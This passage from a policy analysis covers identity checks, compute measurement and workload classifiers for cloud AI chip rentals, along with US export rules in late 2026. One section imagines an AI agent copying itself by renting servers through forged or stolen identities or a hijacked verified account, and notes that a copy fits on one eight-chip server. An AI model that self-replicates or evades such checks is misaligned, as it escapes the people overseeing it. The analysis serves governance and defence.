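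A provider could be exempted from most of these duties if it ran an approved program to deter abuse. It would have to identify and respond to warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, oversee its resellers and have senior management approve the arrangements. Before granting an exemption, the Secretary of Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence authorities, and consider whether the provider shared analysis with others in the industry and cooperated voluntarily with investigators. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time. This exchange is reasonable for catching hackers, since an account's activity may reveal more than its owner's identity documents. It works less well for frontier AI, because a company can train a model without doing anything that looks like abuse. An exempt provider would still have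 to report large training runs by foreign customers, but it would no longer have to run the CIP meant to establish who those customers were.

The Secretary would have the 2021 order's power to restrict customers by country or by name. The Secretary could use it only in response to malicious cyber activity, such as a pattern of renting American servers for attacks, and would have to weigh the harm to legitimate business. A restriction would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, so the Singapore company could finish its four-month training run first.

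### A light check for everyone

Egan and Heim suggested a tiered scheme in which something like the 2024 proposed rule could serve as the light check and their own list as the full one. Alerts at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would give a growing customer time to complete the full check before crossing it. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because frontier developers use far more compute than most other customers.

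For a customer renting eight chips, the provider would have a name, contact details and a means of payment, and under the 2024 proposed rule the names of any beneficial owners. It would probably not know what the chips were for, where the money came from or whether the customer was letting someone else use them. If the light tier treated foreign and American customers differently, as the proposed rule does, the provider would know even less about the Americans because it would not have to verify their identities. A file on one small customer also would not show that the same people control another account, since finding that out requires comparing customers with each other. The light check would mainly give investigators a place to start if something went wrong.

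Customers also change. A start-up that passed the light check with eight chips may return two years later with new owners and ask for 8,000. Banks face a similar problem when existing customers open new accounts. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal to make permanent a relaxation that spares banks from collecting owners' details again each time. The law firm welcomes the proposal because it sees little value in repeating the same questions. A compute provider could follow that approach for routine purchases, but a thousandfold increase in an order is a good reason to ask again. The 2024 proposed rule would require customers to report new beneficial owners and providers to recheck information periodically.

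### Shell companies and the missing register

A shell company, which exists legally but does little or no business of its own, can hide the person who really controls an order. A nominee can hide that person further by holding shares or a directorship for them under the nominee's own name. If the owner of the British Virgin Islands holding company is a nominee, the Singapore company may give false answers about who controls it that match every document in the file.

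Egan and Heim gave two replies to this in 2023. The first was a new federal register of company owners, created under the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, who owned or controlled them. Much of that register has since gone. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that the Treasury, after a series of court challenges, announced in March 2025 that it would stop enforcing the requirement against American companies and citizens, and exempted them by an interim rule later that month. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising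 national security, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026).

Companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report their foreign owners. If the Singapore company registered in California, it would have to name its founder to FinCEN, provided no other exemption applied. If the same founder created a Delaware company to place the order, that company would report nothing. This is backwards for a scheme concerned with foreign control. The exemption for US-formed companies harms providers only indirectly, because the law had opened the register only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. But officials following up a provider's report have lost a source that could have contradicted what the customer said. Banks must still collect owners' details when a company opens its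 first account, so a provider can ask the applicant for the same papers, but it cannot check them against the bank's file.

The other reply has held up better. So few customers need compute at this scale that a government team could investigate each one and make spot checks. The team could also examine more than ownership papers. Someone has to supply $65 million, and the company needs engineers, training data and a reason to want the model. A shell company with no staff and a new director would look odd to the provider's sales team before anyone checked a register. Shell companies remain effective for cheap orders, which don't attract this attention.

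### Resellers and the hidden user

A real company with staff can also rent chips for somebody else. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In an arrangement like that, a provider could verify everything about the company that signed the contract and still not know who was using the chips.

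The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a customer as whoever contracts with the provider, and made resellers responsible for identifying their own customers. American resellers would count as providers. Foreign resellers would need a written customer identification program (CIP) of the same standard, and the American provider would have to make sure they followed it. If there was evidence that a reseller had not, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This gives resellers a strong commercial reason to comply. But the provider would mostly see the reseller's procedures and not its customers' files, so a reseller with excellent written procedures could still hide a customer.

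The US government has relied on a similar chain of trust for chips sold to China. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) permits certain exports if, among other conditions, the recipient follows "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The exporter must then depend on a check by a company in the country the controls target.

Egan and Heim would instead have the provider ask customers about their subtenants. In the Singapore case, the university laboratory would appear in the file, and the provider could screen it too. Honest customers would disclose their subletting, and those who concealed it would be making a false statement, which helps a prosecutor or a provider that wants to end the contract. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule covers compute provided "to or for" the companies it targets, so it can apply even when an intermediary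 signs the contract, although somebody still has to discover whom the intermediary is working for. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials themselves might search for signs of undisclosed resale, for example on hidden online markets.

### Forged documents and borrowed identities

In 2021, when Commerce first asked for comments on identity checks for cloud customers, some respondents doubted the checks would work because experienced attackers knew how to get around them. Generative AI has strengthened that objection. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that criminals were using it to create or alter identity documents, sometimes combining the images with stolen personal details. A provider that accepts an uploaded passport and a photograph is relying on evidence that is now much easier to fake.

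A provider can best establish who a large customer is by relying less on what the customer sends. If staff get the company record directly from the Singapore register, a forged certificate of incorporation will not match it. Payment from a bank account in the company's name means that the bank has also checked the company. A stolen identity is harder to detect, because the company and its documents are genuine and only the person presenting them is an impostor. The provider can check for this by contacting the company through a phone number or address it has found independently. These steps might take days, which is acceptable when the customer is planning a four-month project.

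Small customers expect an account within minutes, so providers have to automate the check, and forged images work best against automated checks. The 2024 proposed rule would require providers to explain how they establish that documents are valid and to make provision for people whose stolen details someone has used to open an account, but it doesn't prescribe a technical defence. It also lists suspicious identity evidence and reports from victims of identity theft among the warning signs for providers that seek the exemption. Each provider would have to keep up with forgers itself, prompted mainly by the annual review.

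### When the customer is an AI agent

Egan and Heim gave another reason for identity checks in a footnote. They imagined an AI model behaving like a computer worm and trying to acquire more compute, for instance to run copies of itself. They argued that this would be harder if providers served only legitimate legal entities.

The argument does not require a provider to work out whether a person or a program is filling in the form. An AI agent may properly order servers on its employer's account, and the employer remains the customer. Under the 2024 proposed rule, a customer must be a person or an organisation, so an agent acting for no one could not pass the check honestly. It would need a stolen or forged identity, or a person willing to lend it one. Human fraudsters can defeat the check with AI-generated documents, so it offers only limited protection against an AI agent, and it offers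 none if the agent takes over an account that a provider has already verified.

An AI agent trying to copy itself would use far less compute than a threshold designed for frontier training, so the full check would never apply to it. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A copy fits on one rented server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory and costs $22.58 an hour by IFP's figures. If identity checks are to stop such an agent, the light check has to do it, and it has to cover American accounts as well as foreign ones.

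## How a provider can measure what a customer uses

A scheme with a light check for small customers and a full check for large ones works only if the provider can tell them apart. The provider has billing records, readings from its machines and whatever the customer says about the project. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to use this information. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used. Workload classification infers from technical data whether the customer is training a model, running one or doing something else.

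### From chip-hours to FLOP

The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for the AI Act include a method for estimating training compute from hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies it with this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The provider can get N and L from its bills, and H from the chip's data sheet once it knows or assumes a number format. It does not normally know U, which depends on how busy the customer's software keeps the chips.

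*EngGPT2* (2026) publishes all four figures for a real language model. Its developers used about 250,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, an older chip with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, and achieved an average utilisation of around 21 percent:

250,000 × 3,600 × (3.12×10^14) × 0.21 = 5.9×10^22 FLOP

EngGPT2's developers added up the compute for each training phase separately and got 5.7×10^22 FLOP. If a provider had rented out the chips and assumed 40 percent utilisation, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does for the largest training runs, it would have estimated 1.1×10^23 FLOP. The European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, so the provider would have wrongly placed EngGPT2 above that threshold.

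A provider's estimate of a customer's total compute is wrong by the same factor as the utilisation it assumes, so assuming twice the true utilisation doubles the total. Exact billing records do not reduce this error, and a longer run does not average it out, because the same wrong factor multiplies every hour.

Published figures for utilisation vary widely. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, close to the usual assumption. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady training on B300s, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia engineers found an average of about 20 percent over two weeks in a group of the company's own clusters, although it gives 35 to 50 percent as the healthy range.

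At the other extreme, *Thomson*'s total for the larger model implies about 65 percent utilisation overall. Assuming a flat 30 percent would have given less than half that total. The total may be too high, because the developers measured utilisation on their smaller model, including 85 percent in one stage, and applied the results to the larger one.

| Training work | Utilisation | Estimate at an assumed 40%, relative to the true total |
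|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, on H100s | 38–43% | 0.9 to 1.05 times |
| EngGPT2, on A100s | 21% | 1.9 times |
| Beam, on B300s | 18–21% | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| Nvidia's own clusters, average | about 20% | 2 times |
| Thomson's larger model, on B200s | about 65% | 0.6 times |

For most customers, the provider can set U to 1 instead of estimating utilisation. The chips that trained Thomson's larger model could have performed at most 7.1×10^23 FLOP at full speed, so the model would have been far below the EU's 10^25 line at any utilisation. A provider can use its bills alone to clear such customers, and then look more closely at those whose maximum exceeds the threshold.

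### Measuring utilisation

For the remaining customers, a provider may be able to measure utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues do this with two readings that Nvidia's chips already produce. The first is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are working. These units do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI. The second is the chip's current clock speed, which falls when the chip gets too hot or draws too much power. If the units work in 40 percent of cycles and the clock runs at 90 percent of its maximum speed, utilisation is about 36 percent. The method needs no change to the customer's software and does not depend on the number format.

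In controlled tests, utilisation estimated from the chips' counters came within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding, the extra zeros that chips multiply when a matrix does not divide evenly into blocks. On 608 real training jobs, the estimate matched the utilisation reported by the training software less closely, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54 percent while the counters showed 26 percent, because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. An honest customer can therefore report a figure that is wrong by a factor of two.

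The counters record every operation a chip performs, including padding and any results it calculates twice to save memory. The Beam developers leave such repeated work out of their utilisation figure. A rule based on measured FLOP would have to specify whether these extra operations count. The readings also cover experiments and abandoned runs. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run, so a provider that attributes all of a customer's usage to one training run may overstate that run's compute by the same factor.

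Nvidia took these readings on its own clusters. A cloud provider would need privileged software access to the rented machines to take them, and would have to tell customers in its terms of service what it collects. Without that access, it can still measure power use and network traffic, but Heim and colleagues caution that power use does not rise in proportion to the work done.

### Warning levels and advance orders

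Even a perfect meter measures only what a customer has used so far. Some contracts fix the total at signing, but other customers buy more as their project grows. The provider would therefore keep a running count of each customer's use, and Egan and Heim's alerts would go off at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold to leave time for the full check.

Alerts also give some protection against a wrong utilisation figure. If the provider assumes 40 percent and the customer achieves 50 percent, the customer reaches the threshold just as the provider's count reaches 80 percent of it. If the customer achieves only 20 percent, the provider overcounts, and a customer without a completed check would lose access after using half the compute the rule allows.

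The warning time an alert gives depends on the size of the cluster. The table assumes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation.

| Customer's cluster | FLOP per day | Days to 50% alert | Days to 80% alert | Days to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 2.6×10^22 | 192 | 308 | 385 |
| 8,000 H200s | 2.7×10^23 | 18 | 29 | 37 |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.4×10^24 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

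The company in Singapore with 8,000 H200s would have eighteen days between the first alert and the threshold, which is probably enough to produce ownership papers. A frontier developer would have less than two days, so the provider needs to act when the developer places its order. The provider can multiply the cluster's daily output by the length of the contract to see that the customer will pass the threshold.

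A provider usually receives a large order well in advance. According to Heim and Egan, orders for more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation in late 2023. Providers often design a cluster for one large customer, so their engineers learn how many chips the customer needs and how to connect them. Providers also have their own reasons to investigate a customer who will owe them hundreds of millions of dollars.

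Under the assumptions in the table, a customer with 512 H100s would take about nineteen months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A customer with 512 B300s, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists at a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, would take about eight months. As chips get faster, customers can do more computation with orders too small to involve the sales staff. If chips also become plentiful enough for customers to order thousands online, the provider will have to rely more on its running count.

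### What training looks like from outside

An order for thousands of connected chips suggests training, but a company may also need thousands of chips to serve a popular chatbot. The two uses leave different traces because the chips cooperate differently. In each step of training, a chip works backwards through the model to calculate how the parameters should change, and the whole cluster shares the results before updating them. A chip that only runs a finished model does no backward calculation and no update, and it needs to exchange data with only the few chips that hold the same copy. Heim and Egan list signs that a provider can observe without reading code or data:

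| What the provider can observe | Training a large model | Running a model for many users |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Fast links across the whole cluster | Fast links within small groups, which can be in separate data centres |
| Traffic inside the cluster | Heavy, with regular bursts among most of the chips | Mostly within each group |
| Traffic to the outside | Little | A steady flow of replies to many addresses |
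| Activity over time | Nearly constant, with irregular interruptions | Often lower when users are asleep |

Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such readings to improve their services. Some providers also already infer customers' activity from technical signs, using systems that recognise cryptocurrency mining, which their terms restrict.

A provider can use network traffic to tell which chips are working together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud has used since October 2024 to find faults on a platform for training language models. The platform's engineers know which machines a customer has rented, but not how many training jobs the customer runs on them. The system reads the network switches' records of which chips exchanged data. It puts chips that exchanged data in the same group and merges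 groups that share a chip. Because traffic inside one machine never reaches a switch, the system also uses the layout of the data centre to join groups on the same machines. From one minute of traffic, it sorted 2,880 chips into 19 jobs, and the teams running those jobs confirmed the result. It also reconstructed the timing of a 1,024-chip job with an error below 0.3 percent.

This could improve compute accounting considerably, because the provider could assign chip-hours to individual jobs instead of counting all of the customer's usage as one job. But every job on the test cluster was a training job, so the result doesn't show how often the system would mistake other work for training.

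### How accurate the classifiers are

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether the current a chip draws can show what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other states and tasks, including an idle chip. The researchers recorded each model while it was answering prompts and under three kinds of training. Their classifier first separated AI work from everything else, then separated training from running a model. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were new to it. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both misses and false alarms, averaged 0.955 out of a possible 1 over the three classes.

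The parameter update was the most useful signal for identifying training. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less current than during the heavy calculations before it. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, which made training easier to detect than it would be for a very large model with long steps. The study also used one chip and fairly small models, so it does not show how well the method would work on a cluster of thousands of chips.

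*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides the best evidence on false alarms over longer periods. Kimpson also recorded the current of one H200, but fitted the detector only to the work that the operator had declared, so that anything unfamiliar would stand out. The detector wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of five-second windows while the chip was generating text and 0.1 percent while it was idle. When three windows out of five had to look suspicious before the detector raised an alarm, there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 8,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, a provider would get about 900 an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A provider could wait until many chips agreed, but nobody has yet shown how well that works.

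One power meter can cover a whole building, which avoids the need for thousands of sensors. In a large training run, the chips alternate in unison between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power demand rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It recognised at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a constantly monitored site. They tested it only on simulated power data in which one job used 90 percent of the computing power. Because the detector responds to the rhythm itself, another task with a similar cycle would also set it off.

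Even a classifier with a low error rate can wrongly flag many customers when few jobs are frontier training runs. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, and its classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time. It would find nine or ten of the runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. If the provider first excluded jobs on small clusters and had 50 left, including the ten runs, it would wrongly flag only two. Heim and colleagues recommend starting with size for this reason, and warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They propose that the provider ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declaration with the technical signs, and follow up when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. Questioning a flagged customer before reporting them seems right, because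 these classifiers have not been proven to work against customers who try to mislead them.

Methods that rely on the difference between training a model and running it may become less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as they converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them.

### What the signals leave out

A provider that identifies a large training run still does not know what the model is for. The chips multiply matrices in much the same way whether a language model is learning from novels or chemistry papers. The provider can measure how much data enters the cluster, but not what the data contains, so it could not on its own have applied the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models.

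The signals also do not show whether two jobs trained the same model. Developers routinely save a model and train it further weeks later, often on different machines. The network records then show two separate groups of chips, and the traffic patterns do not prove that the second job started from the parameters the first one produced. To apply a threshold on one model's total FLOP, the provider has to ask the customer whether the jobs are connected, and it cannot confirm the answer without looking at the customer's code or files. Heim and colleagues reject giving providers general access to them because cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data except in narrow circumstances, such as a legal order.

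Confidential computing would further limit what the provider can see. Processors such as the H100 can create a protected area that hides the customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machine. Hospitals, banks and AI developers worried about model theft have good reasons to want this. The provider would still know how many chips the customer rents, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves between machines. It could no longer inspect the work inside a machine, and it might lose some of the detailed readings it needs to measure utilisation. Without those readings, it would have to go back to assuming a utilisation rate, which introduces errors.

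The same technology could also give the provider reliable information that it cannot get today. A customer could use evidence produced by the protected area to prove how much compute a training run consumed, or that the run did not use a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use, and that researchers had studied them less for training than for checking finished models. The customer would have to agree to produce the proof, so a provider could rely on getting one only if the law or the rental contract required it.

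## What the law requires in late 2026

American law requires much less of compute providers than Egan and Heim or the 2024 proposed rule would have. As of December 2026, no federal law makes providers identify all their large customers, keep files on them or tell the government about large training runs. Sanctions law forbids business with listed persons, which gives providers a reason to screen names. Since 19 November 2026, companies that supply advanced chips to foreign data centres may need a licence if Chinese companies will use those chips remotely. Most other federal measures are unfinished, revoked or advisory.

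| Measure | What it means for compute providers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Told Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers | Not revoked, but binds only the department |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Told Commerce to propose reports on foreign customers' training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 2024 proposed rule | Identity checks and training reports | Not finalised |
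| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licences for advanced chips | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |
| Guidance of May 2025 | Warned against helping to train models for weapons or military intelligence | Advice on existing rules |
| January 2026 rule | Chinese buyers of certain chips must check remote users | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would bring remote access under export-control law | Passed by the House, not enacted |
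| November 2026 rule | Licence for chips in foreign data centres that serve certain countries' companies | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

### Two orders and an unfinished rule

The 2024 proposed rule contained two duties that came from different executive orders. The duty to run an identification program implemented the 2021 order, while the duty to report foreign customers' training runs came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

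The reporting duty would have given a provider 15 days to notify the Commerce Department once it knew that a foreign customer's order could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, contact details, means of payment and internet addresses. It would also have described the training run, including the estimated number of operations, the planned start and finish, and the customer's security practices. Foreign resellers would have sent the same information to their American provider, which would have passed it on to the department. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a very large cluster, and the proposed rule would have let the department replace it with other technical conditions.

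The reporting duty did not cover American customers. The department planned to learn about their training runs directly from the developers, and in September 2024 it proposed requiring quarterly reports from American companies that were training models with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring the largest clusters.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for both kinds of training report. He left his own 2021 order in place. Public comment on the 2024 proposed rule closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn the proposal since. It could still finish the identification program under the 2021 order. It would probably need a new order or a different statute to revive the training reports.

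### Guidance, chip sales and Congress

The government then turned from cyberattacks and frontier training to China. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it published guidance for companies that sell or rent out advanced chips. Under the guidance, a company might need a licence if it knew that a customer would use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This included cloud companies, because existing rules restrict the support that Americans may give to such projects. The warning did not cover a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia to train a commercial chatbot, unless the provider knew of a military purpose.

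The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased direct sales of certain chips to China and Macau in January 2026. It replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, so the H200 qualifies and the B300, at 60,000, does not. This was the first US rule to require KYC checks at a data centre for such sales to China, but the checks cover only the chips sold under these licences.

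Congress has meanwhile considered a broader power in the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 export-control statute to remote use of controlled items. The Commerce Department could then require a licence for the rental itself. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. The bill had bipartisan support, but industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving the US government so much power over a service that crosses borders. It had not become law when the Bureau issued its own rule in November.

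In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss a package of bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described the package as a small subset of dozens of related measures. The best known of these measures concern where chips are and who may buy them. The Chip Security Act, for example, would require a way to verify a chip's location, which would help to find smuggled hardware but not to identify who was logged in to it.

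*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still gathering information on how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Three months later, the government published the November 2026 rule amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

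### How a chip licence reaches a rental

The Bureau had for years held in its own legal opinions that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces this position to January 2009. The Bureau reaffirmed it in 2014. An export happens when hardware, software or technology leaves the country. A customer in Shanghai who logged in to a server in Tokyo used the hardware but did not receive it, so the rental needed no licence even if the customer could not have bought the server.

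The November 2026 rule keeps this position but works around it by regulating the chips based on what they will be used for, an approach known as an end-use control. Suppose an American company sells 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 15.8 million, to a data centre in Japan. If the seller knows that a Shanghai AI company will rent all of them, it needs a licence to ship them. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so it may approve the sale.

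Suppose the data centre bought the chips for Japanese customers and signs the Shanghai company two years later. The export regulations also cover transfers within a foreign country, including a change in how an item is used, so they can apply even though nothing crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, responsible for obtaining a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Otherwise a data centre could avoid the rule by signing the customer after the chips arrived.

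The rule also covers chips that never pass through the United States. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but American export law covers certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and the November 2026 rule keeps that coverage worldwide for advanced chips. The rule applies to foreign servers that contain these American chips, too. Many export rules exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts, but this one does not.

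Whether a licence is necessary depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The listed places are Macau and Country Group D:5, the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Iran and North Korea. A data centre in Norway is therefore covered if it supplies enough compute to a company based in Beijing, but a Norwegian company does not become a covered customer by opening an office in Beijing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres in the embargoed countries.

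Whether a supplier has broken this rule depends largely on what it knew, and "knowledge" is defined as broadly here as in the 2024 proposed rule. An American seller that ships to Japan after asking sensible questions and receiving convincing false answers has not broken the rule. If the seller noticed that the buyer had no other customers and that every engineer on the project worked for the Shanghai company, it would have trouble claiming ignorance. The Japanese operator usually knows more than the seller because it signs the rental contract and sees who logs in.

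### What counts towards 12 million TPP

The threshold, which about 760 H100s would reach, applies to capacity in one data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough. If one company rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, each site provides 6.3 million TPP. If the two sites operate as one system, their combined 12.6 million TPP exceeds the threshold and the supplier needs a licence.

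The linking provision prevents an operator from counting one cluster as two by splitting it between two buildings. It adds up connected facilities, not everything a customer rents. If unrelated companies with no shared system owned the Tokyo and Osaka sites, the provision, as Morrison Foerster describes it, would not combine them, even if the same customer rented both.

It is less clear whether the line applies to each covered customer or to all of them together. If a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, each company gets 4.7 million TPP and the three together get 14.2 million. Nobody needs a licence if the line applies to each customer, but the operator's next shipment needs one if it applies to the data centre's total for covered customers.

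The Bureau's published explanation doesn't settle whether compute is counted separately for each customer or in total. Its description of the new provision refers to significant compute provided to or for "an entity", which favours counting each customer separately, and Wiley's summary also uses the singular. Elsewhere, the Bureau refers to data centres that supply "companies". Morrison Foerster also use the plural and describe a limit on the access provided at one data centre or a linked group, which sounds more like a total. Legal drafters often use the singular to include the plural, so the choice of noun is weak evidence.

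The word "aggregate" doesn't necessarily imply a sum over customers, because it can refer to a sum over chips. Earlier export regulations, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, had licence applicants calculate aggregate total processing performance (TPP) by adding the TPP of each chip.

Each reading fits part of the rule's purpose. Counting customers separately makes sense because a company trains a model with the chips it controls, so three small unrelated customers do not have the capability of one large one. But a data centre cannot easily prove that three customers are unrelated, and a limit on their total removes much of the benefit of using several names. Morrison Foerster identifies the aggregation method as a key issue for public comment. Until the Bureau settles the method, a cautious operator would add its covered customers together. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider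 separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest, which would make the total easier to track.

### Checks, exemptions and deadlines

The Bureau requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This inquiry is broader than the licence test. A supplier needs no licence to supply a Singapore company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, but if that company has a large shareholder in Shenzhen, the supplier must examine the shareholding before concluding that no licence is needed.

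The duty differs from the 2024 customer identification program in purpose and form. It exists to help suppliers decide whether they need a licence, and the Bureau's explanation does not set out a standard customer file or an annual certification to the government. Two data centres could therefore ask very different questions about the same customer, and whether either had done enough might become clear only in an investigation.

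Suppliers do not need a licence under this control for chips used in "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. The Bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese founder of TikTok. But ByteDance also develops language models, and the same chips can be used for both. A supplier that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, but the researchers who tested workload classifiers did not check whether a provider could tell a large recommender from a language model on a cluster of thousands of chips.

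Data centres that were already providing significant compute to covered customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". This would mainly affect their future chip purchases, so it should matter more to operators that are still expanding than to those that already have the hardware they need. According to Morrison Foerster, there is also room to contest several of the Bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely, so some operators may dispute whether they need a licence at all.

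A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The American government could penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States or their access to chips. The licence requirement may matter more to a Malaysian data centre than the 12 million line, since the data centre needs a licence for new chips even if all its customers are Malaysian.

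### What the rule leaves alone

The November 2026 rule is a licence requirement aimed at companies from certain countries. It does not create a general duty to identify large customers or report their training runs. If a French company rents 50,000 chips in Norway to train a frontier model, the supplier must satisfy itself that the customer has no disqualifying parent company and that none of the compute is for a covered company. It can then proceed without telling the Bureau what the French company is doing. The rule does not apply to an American company training the same model in Texas.

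A Chinese company renting chips in Texas also falls outside the licence requirement. The Bureau refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips that stay in the United States undergo none of these. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that American data centres supply about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The group attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026. If those are B300s, they have 300 times the TPP that would trigger the rule abroad. The chip estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000, but even 10,000 B300s would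 have 50 times the triggering TPP.

This gap exists because the law regulates the chip instead of the rental. The Remote Access Security Act could close it by giving the Commerce Department power over remote use, wherever the chip is. A government might have reasons to tolerate the gap. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. An American provider is also easier to subpoena than one in Johor. But unless providers have a duty to identify and report these customers, officials must already know which customers to ask about.

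### First reactions

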